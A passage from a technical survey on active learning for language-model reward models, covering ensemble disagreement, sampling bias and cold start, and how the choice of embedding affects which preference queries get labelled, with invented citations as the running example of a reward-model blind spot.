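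Both effects are strong because the score depends on the square of the difference. When the ridge dominates, increasing the difference from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the score a hundredfold, and reducing it from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the score by a factor of 25. A few labels in the early rounds could therefore determine which way the process goes. In the crowded cluster described earlier, there was a 60% chance that the first 1,000 labels included no invented citation.

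A developer can avoid the limits of a fixed embedding by fine-tuning the whole language model after each round and using its current features to select preference queries, but this requires much more computation.

### Whether disagreement reveals the gap

In early tests with language models, disagreement among reward models trained on the same data was a poor guide to which queries to label. A rule that selects queries by disagreement may therefore miss invented citations that nobody has labelled, because it finds them only if the models disagree about them.

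Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, with a new random final layer and its own random half of the data, and they fine-tuned the whole network. To test active learning, they repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and labelled the one that looked most informative, up to 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison on which the ensemble members disagreed most was no better than choosing at random. Two other rules, one of which looked for predictions near 50%, were no better either.

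To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labellers with a model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. They measured how well disagreement predicted the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and never rose above 0.36, even with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, but they did not test separately pretrained members. Melo and colleagues later pointed to another possible cause. Rules designed to pick one query at a time choose redundant queries when used to fill a batch.

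Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the missing comparison in *Helping or Herding?*, although they used ensembles as rewards rather than to select queries. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Those of the largest size averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

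When one reward model picked the best of several responses and others scored its choice, models from the same pretraining run as the first gave higher scores than models from other runs did. They shared some of the first model's errors, so they were less likely to expose those errors. An ensemble with members from different pretraining runs also worked better as a reward. In best-of-n selection of summaries with the largest models, its choices beat the original policy's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

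Separate pretraining still left some shared errors. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, and labellers preferred and rejected them at similar rates. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In a similar experiment, summaries doubled in length. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so a rule that selects queries by disagreement would probably have sent few examples of them to labellers.

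Adding members doesn't help detect an error they all share. Suppose members overrate invented citations by 1.5 on average, with individual errors varying by about 0.5 around that average. Five members and a hundred members would both have an average error near 1.5 and a spread of about 0.5. The spread measures only how much the members differ from one another, so the shared error doesn't affect it.

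*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a general version of this for policies trained on an ensemble's average reward. As the number $n$ of independently drawn members grows, the trained policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the members' expected reward, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the limit, the result is as good as training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but if the members share a bias, the policy learns it. The paper includes no experiments with ensembles.

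Many current systems use even less varied ensembles than these, because they train only small networks, called heads, on one frozen language model. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes heads on a shared model as a common way to reduce computation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten heads on a frozen two-billion-parameter model, and ten complete copies of that model would have taken up roughly 90 gigabytes.

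*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) notes that ensemble members with a shared backbone can differ in how much weight they give a feature, but not in which features they learn. It therefore predicts that they will be poor at detecting inputs that the backbone cannot represent.

How much sharing a network hurts an ensemble is hard to measure, because separate models also have more parameters. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared five separate models with five heads on a shared network for predicting a robot's movements. Such ensembles tend to be overconfident, with a spread that is too small for their actual error. The separate models improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0, but they had 3.5 times as many parameters. With equal capacity, the improvement was a factor of 1.8, which was too small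 to distinguish from chance in that comparison.

More labels can even make the heads more certain without closing the gap. In the earlier example, 5% of sources are invented, and the vector shows only that an answer has a source. As labels accumulate, every head learns to predict that the sourced answer will be preferred about 95% of the time. If one head predicts 94% and another 96%, the BALD score is only 0.0015 bits. BALD is designed to ignore noise, and given only the embedding, the labels against invented sources look like ordinary noise.

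This also affects how developers evaluate uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts a wrong ranking as confident when the confidence intervals of the two rewards do not overlap. Suppose answers with a source, real or invented, have a reward of 2.9, answers without one have 0, and each interval extends 0.3 either way. Ranking an answer with an invented source above an honest answer without one is then a confident error. But if two answers differ only in whether their source is real or invented, their intervals are identical, so the metric counts the reward model as properly unsure. *RewardUQ* also found that model size and the choice of starting model mattered most for the quality of the estimates, and that most earlier work would have done better starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling.

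Khan and Šiljak (2026) give an example from robotics in *Nothing to Disagree About*. They trained three networks on top of a frozen image encoder to predict what happens when a robot pushes a block. When they made the floor slippery, position error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A change in lighting, which doesn't affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

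The frozen features contained information about the slippery floor, but the networks did not use how the block had responded to earlier pushes. Khan and Šiljak therefore do not expect a more diverse ensemble of the same kind to help. The difference between the prediction and the next observed frame, however, roughly doubled. In preference learning, the equivalent signal is a label that contradicts a confident prediction, which is available only after someone has labelled the query.

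Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that developers look for methods that measure how far a response lies from the preference data, since ensembles tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Such a method might have caught the lists, but it would not catch an invented citation whose vector lies next to those of real citations that labellers have approved.

Ensembles built on different language models have a better chance of exposing errors through disagreement, at least when the errors come from pretraining. Reward models based on Gemma and Llama would disagree about "Love" and "Freedom", while ten heads on Gemma might all give the same answer. To flag an answer with invented citations, at least one member would need to represent whether the cited paper exists and score the answer differently as a result.

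## Sampling bias and cold start

A reward model may never learn to tell invented citations from real ones, even when the embedding clearly separates them. Active learning uses the current model to pick each batch, and that model can be highly confident but wrong about a whole group of examples, which may then never be selected for labeling.

### Confident, wrong and never queried

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show how this happens with data on a single line. The examples fall into four groups, from left to right:

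| Group | Share of the data | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | Negative |
| B | 5% | Positive |
| C | 5% | Negative in the left half, positive in the right half |
| D | 45% | Positive |

The classifier is a threshold that labels everything to its right positive and everything to its left negative. The best threshold lies between A and B and mislabels only the left half of C, 2.5% of the data. A threshold in the middle of C labels all of C correctly but mislabels all of B, for an error of 5%.

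The learner starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly queries the example closest to its current threshold. If it starts with ten labels, there is a 35% chance that all of them come from the two big groups, A and D. In that case, the threshold that fits those labels falls about halfway between A and D, inside C, so every later query comes from C. The learner settles on a threshold in the middle of C, and its error stays at 5% however many labels it collects.

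Every example in B lies well to the left of the threshold, so the learner confidently predicts that it is negative and therefore doesn't query it. Without labels from B, nothing moves the threshold.

The example assumes that the threshold stays in C after the first few queries there. If a learner puts its threshold midway between the nearest negative and positive labels, a positive first label from C could move the threshold towards B, and the learner could find B by luck.

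It also assumes that C never runs out. Li (2020) points out in *Sampling settings in active learning for investigating inconsistency* that in a finite pool, active learning and random choice reach the same result once every example has a label. But this can take many labels. In a pool of 20,000, C has 1,000 examples, of which 500 are negative. After labelling all of C, the learner has to query elsewhere, and B may be the next closest group. But if the learner picks the threshold with the fewest mistakes on its labels, the threshold won't move until more than 500 examples from B are labelled. The learner therefore needs more than 1,500 labels to find the better threshold. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten examples from B and five from the left half of C, which is usually enough to find it.

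One solution is to keep every threshold that fits the labels so far. As Dasgupta explains in *Two faces of active learning*, labels from A and D allow any threshold between those groups. These thresholds classify B differently, so the learner queries it. An ensemble approximates this with a few models, but it works only if at least one of them has a threshold far enough to the left. Another solution is to correct the bias by weighting the labels, as Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford do in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*.

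This problem differs from inseparability because B lies apart from A on the line, so a probe could tell them apart. K-centre selection, which ignores predictions, would soon pick an example from B, and labels from B would then improve the classifier without any change to the embedding. If B's examples had the same positions as A's, k-centre selection would give them no priority, and no threshold could separate the two groups. The minimal-pair test can help a developer identify which of these problems caused a blind spot.

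### Missed clusters and missed classes

Text classifiers fail in the same way when relevant documents form several clusters and the learner never queries some of them. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) call this the missed cluster effect in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*. After 100 rounds of active learning on Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters.

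Their learner started from five relevant and five irrelevant documents and queried the ones the classifier was least sure about. For one category, coded GVIO, it found 54% of the relevant documents after 200 rounds, while a classifier trained on every label found 77%. Of the documents it labeled relevant, 83% were, so checking only those would not have revealed the ones it missed. *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006), an earlier paper by the same team, argues that the bias in actively selected labels makes it hard to tell whether a classifier has learned a class at all, and gives evidence that no general and efficient method can fix this.

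Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, studied a more extreme version, the missed class effect, in which the learner overlooks an entire class. Their task was named entity recognition, marking the words in a text that name people, genes and so on. They built a corpus in which words for cancers outnumbered names of people by 9.4 to 1 and the two never appeared in the same sentence. They varied the seed set, the 20 labelled sentences the learner starts from.

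With a seed set that contained neither kind of word, the learner ignored names of people for more than 4,000 words when it selected single words, and for almost 30,000 when it selected whole sentences. During that time the classifier confidently misclassified those names. It recovered by accident when it mistook a few names for cancer terms it was unsure about and queried them, which lowered its confidence about other names and led to more queries. Random seed sets did not reliably prevent the problem, because some of them contained no names of people.

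The effect almost disappeared on a real biomedical corpus when the learner selected whole sentences. There, 26% of the sentences containing the common class also contained the rare one, so queries about the common class also produced labels for the rare one. Tomanek and colleagues call this co-selection.

These experiments used simple classifiers, and a pretrained language model might already separate the missing groups. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this with DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained model that they fine-tuned after every round. The task was to find the 1.34% of comments in a social media dataset that contained hate speech against religious groups. All 50 examples of such hate speech in the seed set targeted Muslims, so the learner had to find hate speech against other religious groups itself. It then chose 1,000 more comments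 to be labeled. The table gives averages over 25 runs. F1 combines precision and recall in one score.

| Rule | Found, other religions | Found, Muslims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| BALD | 9% | 23% | 0.10 |
| K-centre | 16% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

Least confidence, which is equivalent to entropy sampling with two classes, did worse than random choice on the missing groups. But it also found only 10% of the hate speech against Muslims, so the biased seed set explains only part of its failure. Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled from unlabelled comments, then selects the unlabelled comments that look least like the labelled ones. It found more than three times as much of the hate speech against the missing groups as random choice, yet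 neither rule's F1 was significantly below the experiment's best, 0.18.

Discriminative active learning ignores the main classifier's predictions, so the classifier's confident errors about a group don't stop it from selecting that group's comments. But it uses the classifier's features, so it could not find a group whose features matched those of labelled comments. K-centre selection also ignores predictions, but it did no better than random selection, and Silcock and Löwe could not explain why.

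A biased seed set does not always cause lasting harm. In a second task, the target class combined world news and sport, but the seed set contained no sports articles. Every active rule found 86 to 91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random choice. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the classifier separated those topics well enough to learn sport from the first few labels.

### Before the first label

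Cold start is the stage before any queries are labelled. There is no trained model yet whose uncertainty could guide selection, so the developer can choose queries at random or rely on the embedding alone. According to *SUGFW+* (2026), a paper on medical images, most cold-start methods apply clustering or a similar technique to features from a pretrained network, as TypiClust does.

The usual selection rules can do worse than random choice at cold start. In *Making Your First Choice*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested six such rules on three sets of medical images and an imbalanced set of everyday photographs. Most did worse than random choice on the first batch. The researchers attribute this to two causes.

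First, selection rules such as BALD and entropy pick too many images from a few classes. In a set of colon tissue images with nine classes, 26 randomly chosen images covered 95% of the classes on average, compared with 44% for BALD and 33% for entropy. To test how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues used the true labels to force an equal number of images from each class. With 59 images of blood cells, this raised BALD's score from 83.3 to 89.9 out of 100, closing about two thirds of its gap with ordinary random selection, which scored 93.2.

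The other cause is outliers. Many rules need a trained classifier to tell typical images from odd ones, and at this stage there isn't one. As a remedy, Chen and colleagues trained a network on the unlabelled images, used its features to group the images into 30 clusters, and took typical images from each. This beat random choice by 5.2 points on blood cell images when they labelled 0.1% of the images.

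The benefits of a good first batch may or may not last. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, scores with the first 20 labels correlated strongly with scores at 50 labels (0.67 to 0.92, depending on the rule for later batches). Part of this correlation is automatic, since the 50 labels include the first 20. Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, found that the advantage faded. On aerial photographs, a first batch chosen by clustering features gave an object detector a score of 43.8, against 37.2 for a random batch. Four rounds later, the scores were 56.9 and 56.4. These averages don't show whether performance on rare classes also caught up.

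At this stage, there is also no disagreement score to compensate when a rule neglects crowded clusters.

### What changes for preference queries

These results come from classification, where a classifier makes a definite prediction even for a group it has never encountered. When a reward model compares two responses, whatever they share cancels out. Suppose the embedding has one feature for detail and another for invented sources, and every label so far has depended only on detail. A typical linear reward model might then give detail a weight of 3 and leave invented sources at 0. If two answers are equally detailed but only one invents its source, the model predicts a 50% chance that either one is preferred. Entropy sampling gives this pair top priority, along with every other pair that the reward model cannot rank.

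The confident error appears when a detailed answer with an invented source is compared with a brief, honest one. The reward model predicts a 95% chance that the answer with the invented source is preferred. This gives the pair an entropy of 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for an evenly matched pair, so entropy sampling skips it. D-optimal selection also reduces the pair's weight, by a factor of 5.5 relative to an evenly matched pair, but it adds weight for the unexplored feature, which can outweigh the reduction. The missed cluster effect is therefore most likely to carry over when the neglected behaviour appears alongside something the reward model already favours.

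Co-selection is also weaker here because a preference query yields one verdict on everything at once, whereas Tomanek and colleagues' learner received a label for every word in a sentence. A query chosen for its topic may happen to include an invented citation, which the labeller will see because they read both responses in full. But if the response with the citation wins because it is clearer, the label can even train the reward model to favour invented citations.

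The pool of responses also differs, because a language model writes it. If 0.5% of the model's responses contain invented citations, about 1% of random pairs include at least one such response. A first batch of 125 random queries has a 29% chance of including no invented citations. This assumes the two responses in a pair are independent, but answers to the same prompt usually aren't. A developer can generate more responses, but a kind of response the model never writes cannot enter the pool.

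Once the language model trains against the reward model, errors that overrate a behaviour become easier to catch than errors that underrate one. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated invented citations, and reinforcement learning raised them to about 22% of responses, so even a few random queries would catch them. If the reward model instead underrated a good behaviour by the same amount, the formula would reduce it from 0.5% of responses to about one in 11,000. With so few examples in the pool, labellers would have little chance to correct the mistake.

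A first batch of comparisons can lack certain kinds of difference between responses, but it has no exact counterpart to the class bias that Chen and colleagues describe, because a comparison has only two outcomes and swapping the responses swaps the outcomes. With untrained networks, BALD would favour pairs of responses that are far apart in the embedding, much like Chen and colleagues' outliers, while entropy sampling would favour pairs that are nearly identical. An existing reward model would predict preferences better from the start, but its confident errors would also influence the first batch.

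Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025), in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, tested learning from comparisons with no labels at the start, although on tabular data such as credit records and students' grades. They found the direction in which the data varied most and used each item's position along it to produce provisional labels. A model trained on those labels ranked 79 to 87% of test pairs correctly before it received any real labels. As real labels were added, up to 800, it remained more accurate than models that started without the provisional labels.

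Provisional labels based on the main direction of variation work if that direction matches what people prefer, as it may when wealth or ability affects many columns of a table. In a text embedding, that direction is more likely to reflect topic or style. The labels could then make a reward model confidently wrong in the cases that later queries avoid.

### Sampling by cluster

Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to sample at random within clusters, so that no group depends on the classifier's confidence to get labels:

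1. Arrange the unlabelled pool in a tree. The top is one cluster with everything in it, and each cluster splits into smaller ones, down to single examples.
2. Query random examples from the current clusters.
3. Split a cluster when the labels show that its parts are purer than the whole.
4. Query less from clusters that look pure, but never stop completely.
5. At the end, give every example the majority label of its cluster, and train any model on the result.

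Suppose the tree puts groups A and B into one cluster, and B makes up 10% of it. Then 22 random queries have a 90% chance of finding at least one positive example, after which further labels can justify a split. Swapping the two responses in a preference query reverses its label, so a developer would first have to fix their order, for example by putting the longer one first.

The method comes with a guarantee. Take any division of the pool into $m$ clusters from the tree, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of examples that would be wrong if each cluster took its majority label. For any tolerance $\eta$ of at least $\varepsilon$, and with the setting that Dasgupta and Hsu used in their experiments, it holds with high probability that

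$$\text{error} \le 3\varepsilon + \eta$$

once the number of labels reaches roughly $m/\eta$, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The proof covers a version that samples clusters in proportion to their size.

This guarantee limits the average error, so it gives little protection to a rare behaviour that shares a cluster with a common one. Suppose a cluster holds 10% of the pool and invented citations reverse the correct label in 5% of its queries. The majority label is wrong for all of those queries but adds only 0.5 percentage points to $\varepsilon$, so the method can satisfy the guarantee while using the wrong label for every one of them in training. If the embedding separates these queries from the rest, splitting the cluster further lowers $\varepsilon$ but needs more labels. If their vectors are the same as those of honest answers, the tree cannot separate them, and the developer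 may have to label nearly the whole cluster to find them all.

Hierarchical sampling can find rare groups with far fewer queries than random choice when the representation separates them. In a dataset of 43,500 space shuttle records, the rarest of seven classes made up 0.014%. Random choice needed more than 8,000 queries to find an example of every class, while hierarchical sampling needed 880. But not every representation produces good clusters. Newsgroup posts represented as raw word counts clustered poorly until Dasgupta and Hsu changed the representation.

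Dasgupta and Hsu also describe a case where their adaptive rule does worse than random selection. Two clusters each hold half the data. One has 5% minority labels, which further splitting could isolate, while the other is evenly mixed and no split improves it. The rule queries the mixed cluster ten times as often. In preference data, the mixed cluster could be queries where labellers disagree about tone, and the 5% could be invented citations. Of 1,100 labels, 1,000 would go to the tone queries and 100 to the other cluster, where only about five would cover invented citations, compared with 27 or 28 under random selection.

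## What changes when the embedding is changed

A selection method is representation-dependent if changing the embedding, while keeping the same rule, pool and number of labels, changes which queries it selects and therefore the resulting model. Suppose labellers have already judged an answer about magnesium with a real citation, and the budget allows one more label. The candidates are an answer about melatonin with a real citation and another answer about magnesium with an invented one. K-centre selection picks the candidate farther from the labelled answer, which is the melatonin answer if the embedding mostly reflects topic and the answer with the invented citation if it mostly reflects the reliability of sources.

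The effect on the final model is harder to measure, because in many experiments the selection embedding also supplies that model's features. Suppose a method reaches 74% accuracy with embedding A and 78% with embedding B, while random selection reaches 73% with A's features and 77.5% with B's. The method then added 1 point with A and 0.5 with B, so A was the better embedding for selection even though B gave the more accurate model. A fair comparison needs either a random baseline for each embedding or a final model that doesn't use the selection embedding.

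### Seven embeddings and ten text tasks

*No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) compared seven frozen embeddings on ten text classification tasks. Five came from models near the top of MTEB, a public ranking of embedding models, with scores between 69.6 and 72.3. The other two came from BERT, an older model that scores 38.3, and its successor ModernBERT, which scores 62.6. The paper always used a logistic regression on the embedding as the classifier and repeated every run with five random seeds.

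The first tests compared ways to choose the initial batch, before any labels existed. Across all tasks and embeddings, TypiClust performed best most often for batches of up to about 250 to 300 examples. For larger batches, random choice was competitive. K-centre selection, called CoreSet in the paper, was consistently worse than random choice.

TypiClust's advantage was clearest on Banking77, where the classifier sorts bank customers' questions into 77 classes. If the classes are equally common, a random batch of 100 questions misses about 21 classes, so spreading the labels out can help a lot. A random batch of 300 misses only one or two. With the top-ranked embedding, NV-Embed-v2, the advantage was larger than with BERT and lasted beyond 500 labels. A random batch of that size would almost certainly include every class, so class coverage can't fully explain the advantage.

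TypiClust usually helped more with better-ranked embeddings. The top five models are within 2.7 points of one another on MTEB, so much of the difference in quality is between them and BERT, and using the ranking to choose among the five would be risky.

On QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, TypiClust barely differed from random choice even with 50 labels. Its early advantage was also small and variable on MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Rauch and colleagues suggest that these tasks are simpler, but elsewhere they list MNLI among the complex ones. Another possible reason is that 50 random examples almost always include every class when there are only two or three. It may also matter that the label depends on how two texts relate, which clusters based on topic would not reveal.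 Invented citations are more like MNLI than Banking77 in this respect, because they can occur under any topic.

Rauch and colleagues tested how long the benefit of a good start lasts by running the same selection rules after a TypiClust batch and after a random one. On Banking77 with NV-Embed-v2, the TypiClust start initially raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The difference generally approached zero within 5 to 10 of the 20 rounds, so the advantage could last for a quarter to half of the labelling.

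The best rule for the later rounds depended on both the task and the embedding. Margin sampling, which picks examples whose two most likely classes have similar probabilities, was the top rule 76 to 94% of the time on three easier tasks, including news topic classification. It rarely won on Banking77 or MNLI, where entropy sampling and BADGE did better. BADGE, which uses gradients to combine uncertainty with variety, came first more often with the leading embeddings than with BERT. The exception was Stella, which ranked third on MTEB. K-centre selection did badly throughout, winning only 15% of its comparisons with other rules.

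These results show that the benefit of a selection rule varies with the embedding, at least in the early rounds. They don't show how much of the variation comes from choosing different examples, because a better embedding also gives the logistic regression better features, which can change how much it learns from any batch. Rauch and colleagues did not test models whose internal weights change during active learning.

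### Image embeddings trained without labels

Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, found a larger contrast in image classification. They froze networks trained on unlabelled photographs and trained a single linear layer on top to classify ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories of photograph. TypiClust barely beat the random baseline with an embedding from BYOL, one method of training without labels, but passed 50% accuracy at the same budget with an embedding from another such method, MoCo v3.

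The first result is relative to a baseline and the second is an accuracy, so they don't show how much TypiClust's benefit differed between the embeddings. The linear classifier also used the same embeddings, and nearly every selection rule did better with MoCo v3 in a related test on 50 categories. The BYOL network had trained for 300 passes through the data, against 1,000 for MoCo v3. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a rule that worked with one embedding will work with another.

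A selection rule can also fail because its settings don't suit the new embedding. ProbCover treats an example as covered when a labelled one lies within a fixed radius, and Machnio and colleagues found that this radius caused problems across the embeddings they tried. The same could happen with text. Gao and colleagues measured an average distance between sentences of about 0.2 in e5-large and 0.8 in all-mpnet. With a radius of 0.3, one labelled sentence would cover a typical other sentence in e5-large but not in all-mpnet.

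The embedding may also affect when a developer should switch selection rules. Machnio and colleagues divide active learning into three phases, which favour typical examples, then wide coverage, then uncertain examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training images, the last phase began after about 37,900 labels when they trained the whole network. It began after about 11,000 when they used a frozen embedding from SimCLR, which also needs no labels.

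Those numbers are approximate. Machnio and colleagues found the boundaries by fitting straight segments to their measurements. They chose three segments because three were easier to interpret, although their statistical criterion favoured five. With four segments, the last boundary for SimCLR moves from 11,000 to 16,400 labels. The shift still clearly comes earlier with SimCLR, but part of the difference may come from training only a linear layer instead of a whole network.

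### Whether every region is eventually sampled

The theory behind these phases relies on an assumption that matters for blind spots. It starts from a bound on a model's true error:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{error on labelled data} + d(P, Q) + \text{complexity} + \text{confidence}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of all the data, $Q$ is the distribution from which the selection rule draws examples, and $d$ measures how different they are. The complexity term grows with the model's ability to fit noise, and the confidence term shrinks as more labels are collected.

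Machnio and colleagues assume that the rule eventually reaches every region $A$ with $P(A) > 0$, meaning that for each such region there is a round after which $Q(A)$ stays positive. Answers with invented citations are such a region, since they make up a positive share of the data. They derive from this assumption a lemma that $d(P, Q)$ shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows without limit.

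The lemma doesn't follow, because a positive chance of selection can still be far too small. In the earlier cluster that held 40% of the pool, 5% of the queries had invented citations, so those queries make up 2% of the pool. If a rule always gives the cluster 1% of the labels, they get 0.05% of the labels. Their chance of selection is positive in every round, so the rule satisfies the assumption for this region, but their share of the labels stays 40 times too small. More labels make the estimate of $Q$ more precise without moving $Q$ closer to $P$. The measured phases don't depend on this proof, but the lemma doesn't show that neglect will correct itself.

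A selection rule may not meet even the weak assumption within a realistic budget if its embedding does not capture a distinction. If answers with real and invented citations have identical vectors, a rule that draws at random within their cluster will label some invented citations whenever it labels the cluster. K-centre selection lacks this random chance because it selects exact duplicates of a labelled vector last. When the vectors differ slightly, D-optimal selection with a ridge can also take a very long time to select the unlabelled kind of answer, as in the earlier calculation where almost 20,000 other queries came first.

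A developer could choose the queries for a tenth of the labels at random, which would satisfy the assumption with any embedding. But if a behaviour appears in 0.5% of queries, this guarantees that an average of only one label in 2,000 will cover it.

### Evidence from preference data

Evidence from preference data suggests that the benefit of query selection does not depend strongly on the embedding. Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM, their selection rule that uses both disagreement and prompt novelty, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They used features from language models with 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. The larger models produced much better preference models, but at every size BAL-PM needed about 31 to 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance. BALD, which uses disagreement alone, showed no benefit at any size.

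Each language model has its own random baseline, so the savings in preference labels can be compared across models. If selection depended strongly on feature quality, the saving should have grown with model size. Melo and colleagues nevertheless list heavy reliance on the features as a limitation and expect better language models to reduce it, though their test gives little sign of this between 7 and 140 billion parameters.

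The saving may be stable partly because even a poor embedding can help a rule avoid repeated prompts, since any embedding gives two copies of the same prompt the same vector. The training pool had about 93,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each prompt appeared between six and seven times on average. Melo and colleagues attribute much of BAL-PM's advantage to avoiding redundant choices. Finding the few summaries that contain a subtle false statement takes a much better embedding, and BAL-PM's novelty score doesn't use the summaries at all.

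All three models were also ordinary pretrained language models. They may share blind spots, which would leave the saving unchanged. Equal savings don't mean the rule selected the same queries each time.

Shen and colleagues found similar stability with embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The two versions of D-optimal selection did best with all three, on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. They state a more specific limitation than Melo and colleagues do, which is that selection on last-layer features works only if those features are informative, and this may require an embedding with a strong signal and little noise. They also ask whether embeddings that capture human values differ fundamentally from those that help a model generate text, a question they can't answer by comparing three generative language models.

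Both experiments changed the selection embedding and the reward model's features together. A direct test would change only the selection embedding. The system built by Melikidze and colleagues would suit this test because its final reward model doesn't use that embedding. A developer could select pairs with two different frozen backbones, train the same final model on each set of labels, and compare the results. No published study appears to have done this with preference queries.

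*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studies changes to the features used by the reward model, rather than those used to select queries. The model gives the same reward to all responses that share an embedding. Keeping more dimensions separates more responses and reduces the loss from merging different ones. In synthetic data, though, the finer embedding also exposed more preference cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards can fit a cycle, so some errors may remain even when the model separates more responses.

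### Swaps outside preference learning

The effect of changing the embedding is easier to isolate in other kinds of data selection, where the final model often reads the raw data instead of the embedding. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects examples for fine-tuning models that handle images and text. It scores each example by how much it seems to help the target model, by its quality, and by how far its prompt is from those already chosen. On a general instruction dataset, it beat random selection by 7.3 to 8.9 points, where 100 is the performance after training on all the data. Changing the embedding reduced this gain but didn't eliminate it, perhaps partly because the quality score doesn't depend on the embedding.

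*Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026), which uses a language model's judgements to improve document search, also reports a small difference between embedding models. After 50 judgements, about 40% of the top ten results were relevant with either BGE-base or GTE-base, which both have 768 dimensions. The figure was about 2 percentage points lower with a smaller model that has 384 dimensions.

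Changing the kind of embedding can matter more. *Ordered Semantically Diverse Sampling for Textual Data* (2025) compared an OpenAI embedding with vectors based only on word counts, and scored how well several rules picked varied texts. With word counts, k-centre selection scored 61% worse than the best rule, and random choice 6% worse. With the OpenAI embedding, k-centre selection was 17% worse and random choice 13% worse. Another rule, reverse semantic search, went from 7% worse with word counts to 24% worse with the OpenAI embedding. So the benefit of a better embedding varied by rule, and the rules ranked differently under the two embeddings. These scores measure the variety of the selected texts, not the quality of a model trained on them.

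The embedding also determines what counts as variety. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) found that most of its results held with three embeddings designed to capture meaning, but that an embedding designed to capture writing style could not measure diversity of meaning. If a developer replaces one topic-based embedding with another, the two sets of labels may therefore cover similar examples, and neither may include many invented citations.

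### Why similar averages are weak evidence

An embedding can have an obvious blind spot and still work well for selection on average. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used one diversity rule with several embeddings to choose 200 billion tokens of training text, then trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on each selection. Every embedding beat random selection on average across ordinary benchmarks. One of the simplest, which ignored word order, did about as well as Gecko, a dedicated embedding model. It can't distinguish sentences that differ only by swapped roles, like the earlier ones about the tiger and the snake, but this did not noticeably lower its average score.

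The same problem limits the evidence from Rauch and colleagues. If Banking77's test set has equal numbers of each kind of question, a classifier that gets one kind entirely wrong loses only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. Even after the run that began with a random batch catches up in average accuracy, it may still be missing something the other run learned, or both runs may have missed the same thing.

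Log-likelihood, which Melo and colleagues report, is more sensitive because it penalises confident errors. Suppose invented citations decide 0.5% of comparisons. One reward model gives the correct choice a probability of 75% on those comparisons, and another gives it 5%. Their penalties there are 0.29 and 3.00 (guessing 50% every time gives 0.69), but their averages over the whole test set differ by only 0.014. That difference could be detectable on a large test set, but it would not show that invented citations caused it.

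One of Shen and colleagues' measures could reveal more. They had the reward model choose the best of 500 responses, then scored its choice with an existing reward model in place of human judges. If 0.5% of responses contain an invented citation, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 500 does. A reward model that overrates invented citations would often choose such a response. But the score would fall only if the existing reward model penalised invented citations, and it could have the same blind spot.

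Tests aimed at a specific distinction can separate embeddings that look almost equal on average. In the tests of agreement by Blair and colleagues, e5-large-v2 scored 60.4% on natural examples, only about one point above BGE-large. When the wording was misleading, it scored 26.7%, about 20 points above BGE-large. A developer who compared the two only on natural examples would have had little reason to prefer either. However, these scores measure similarity in the embeddings, not the results of selecting queries with them.

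## Embedding-based selection compared with random selection

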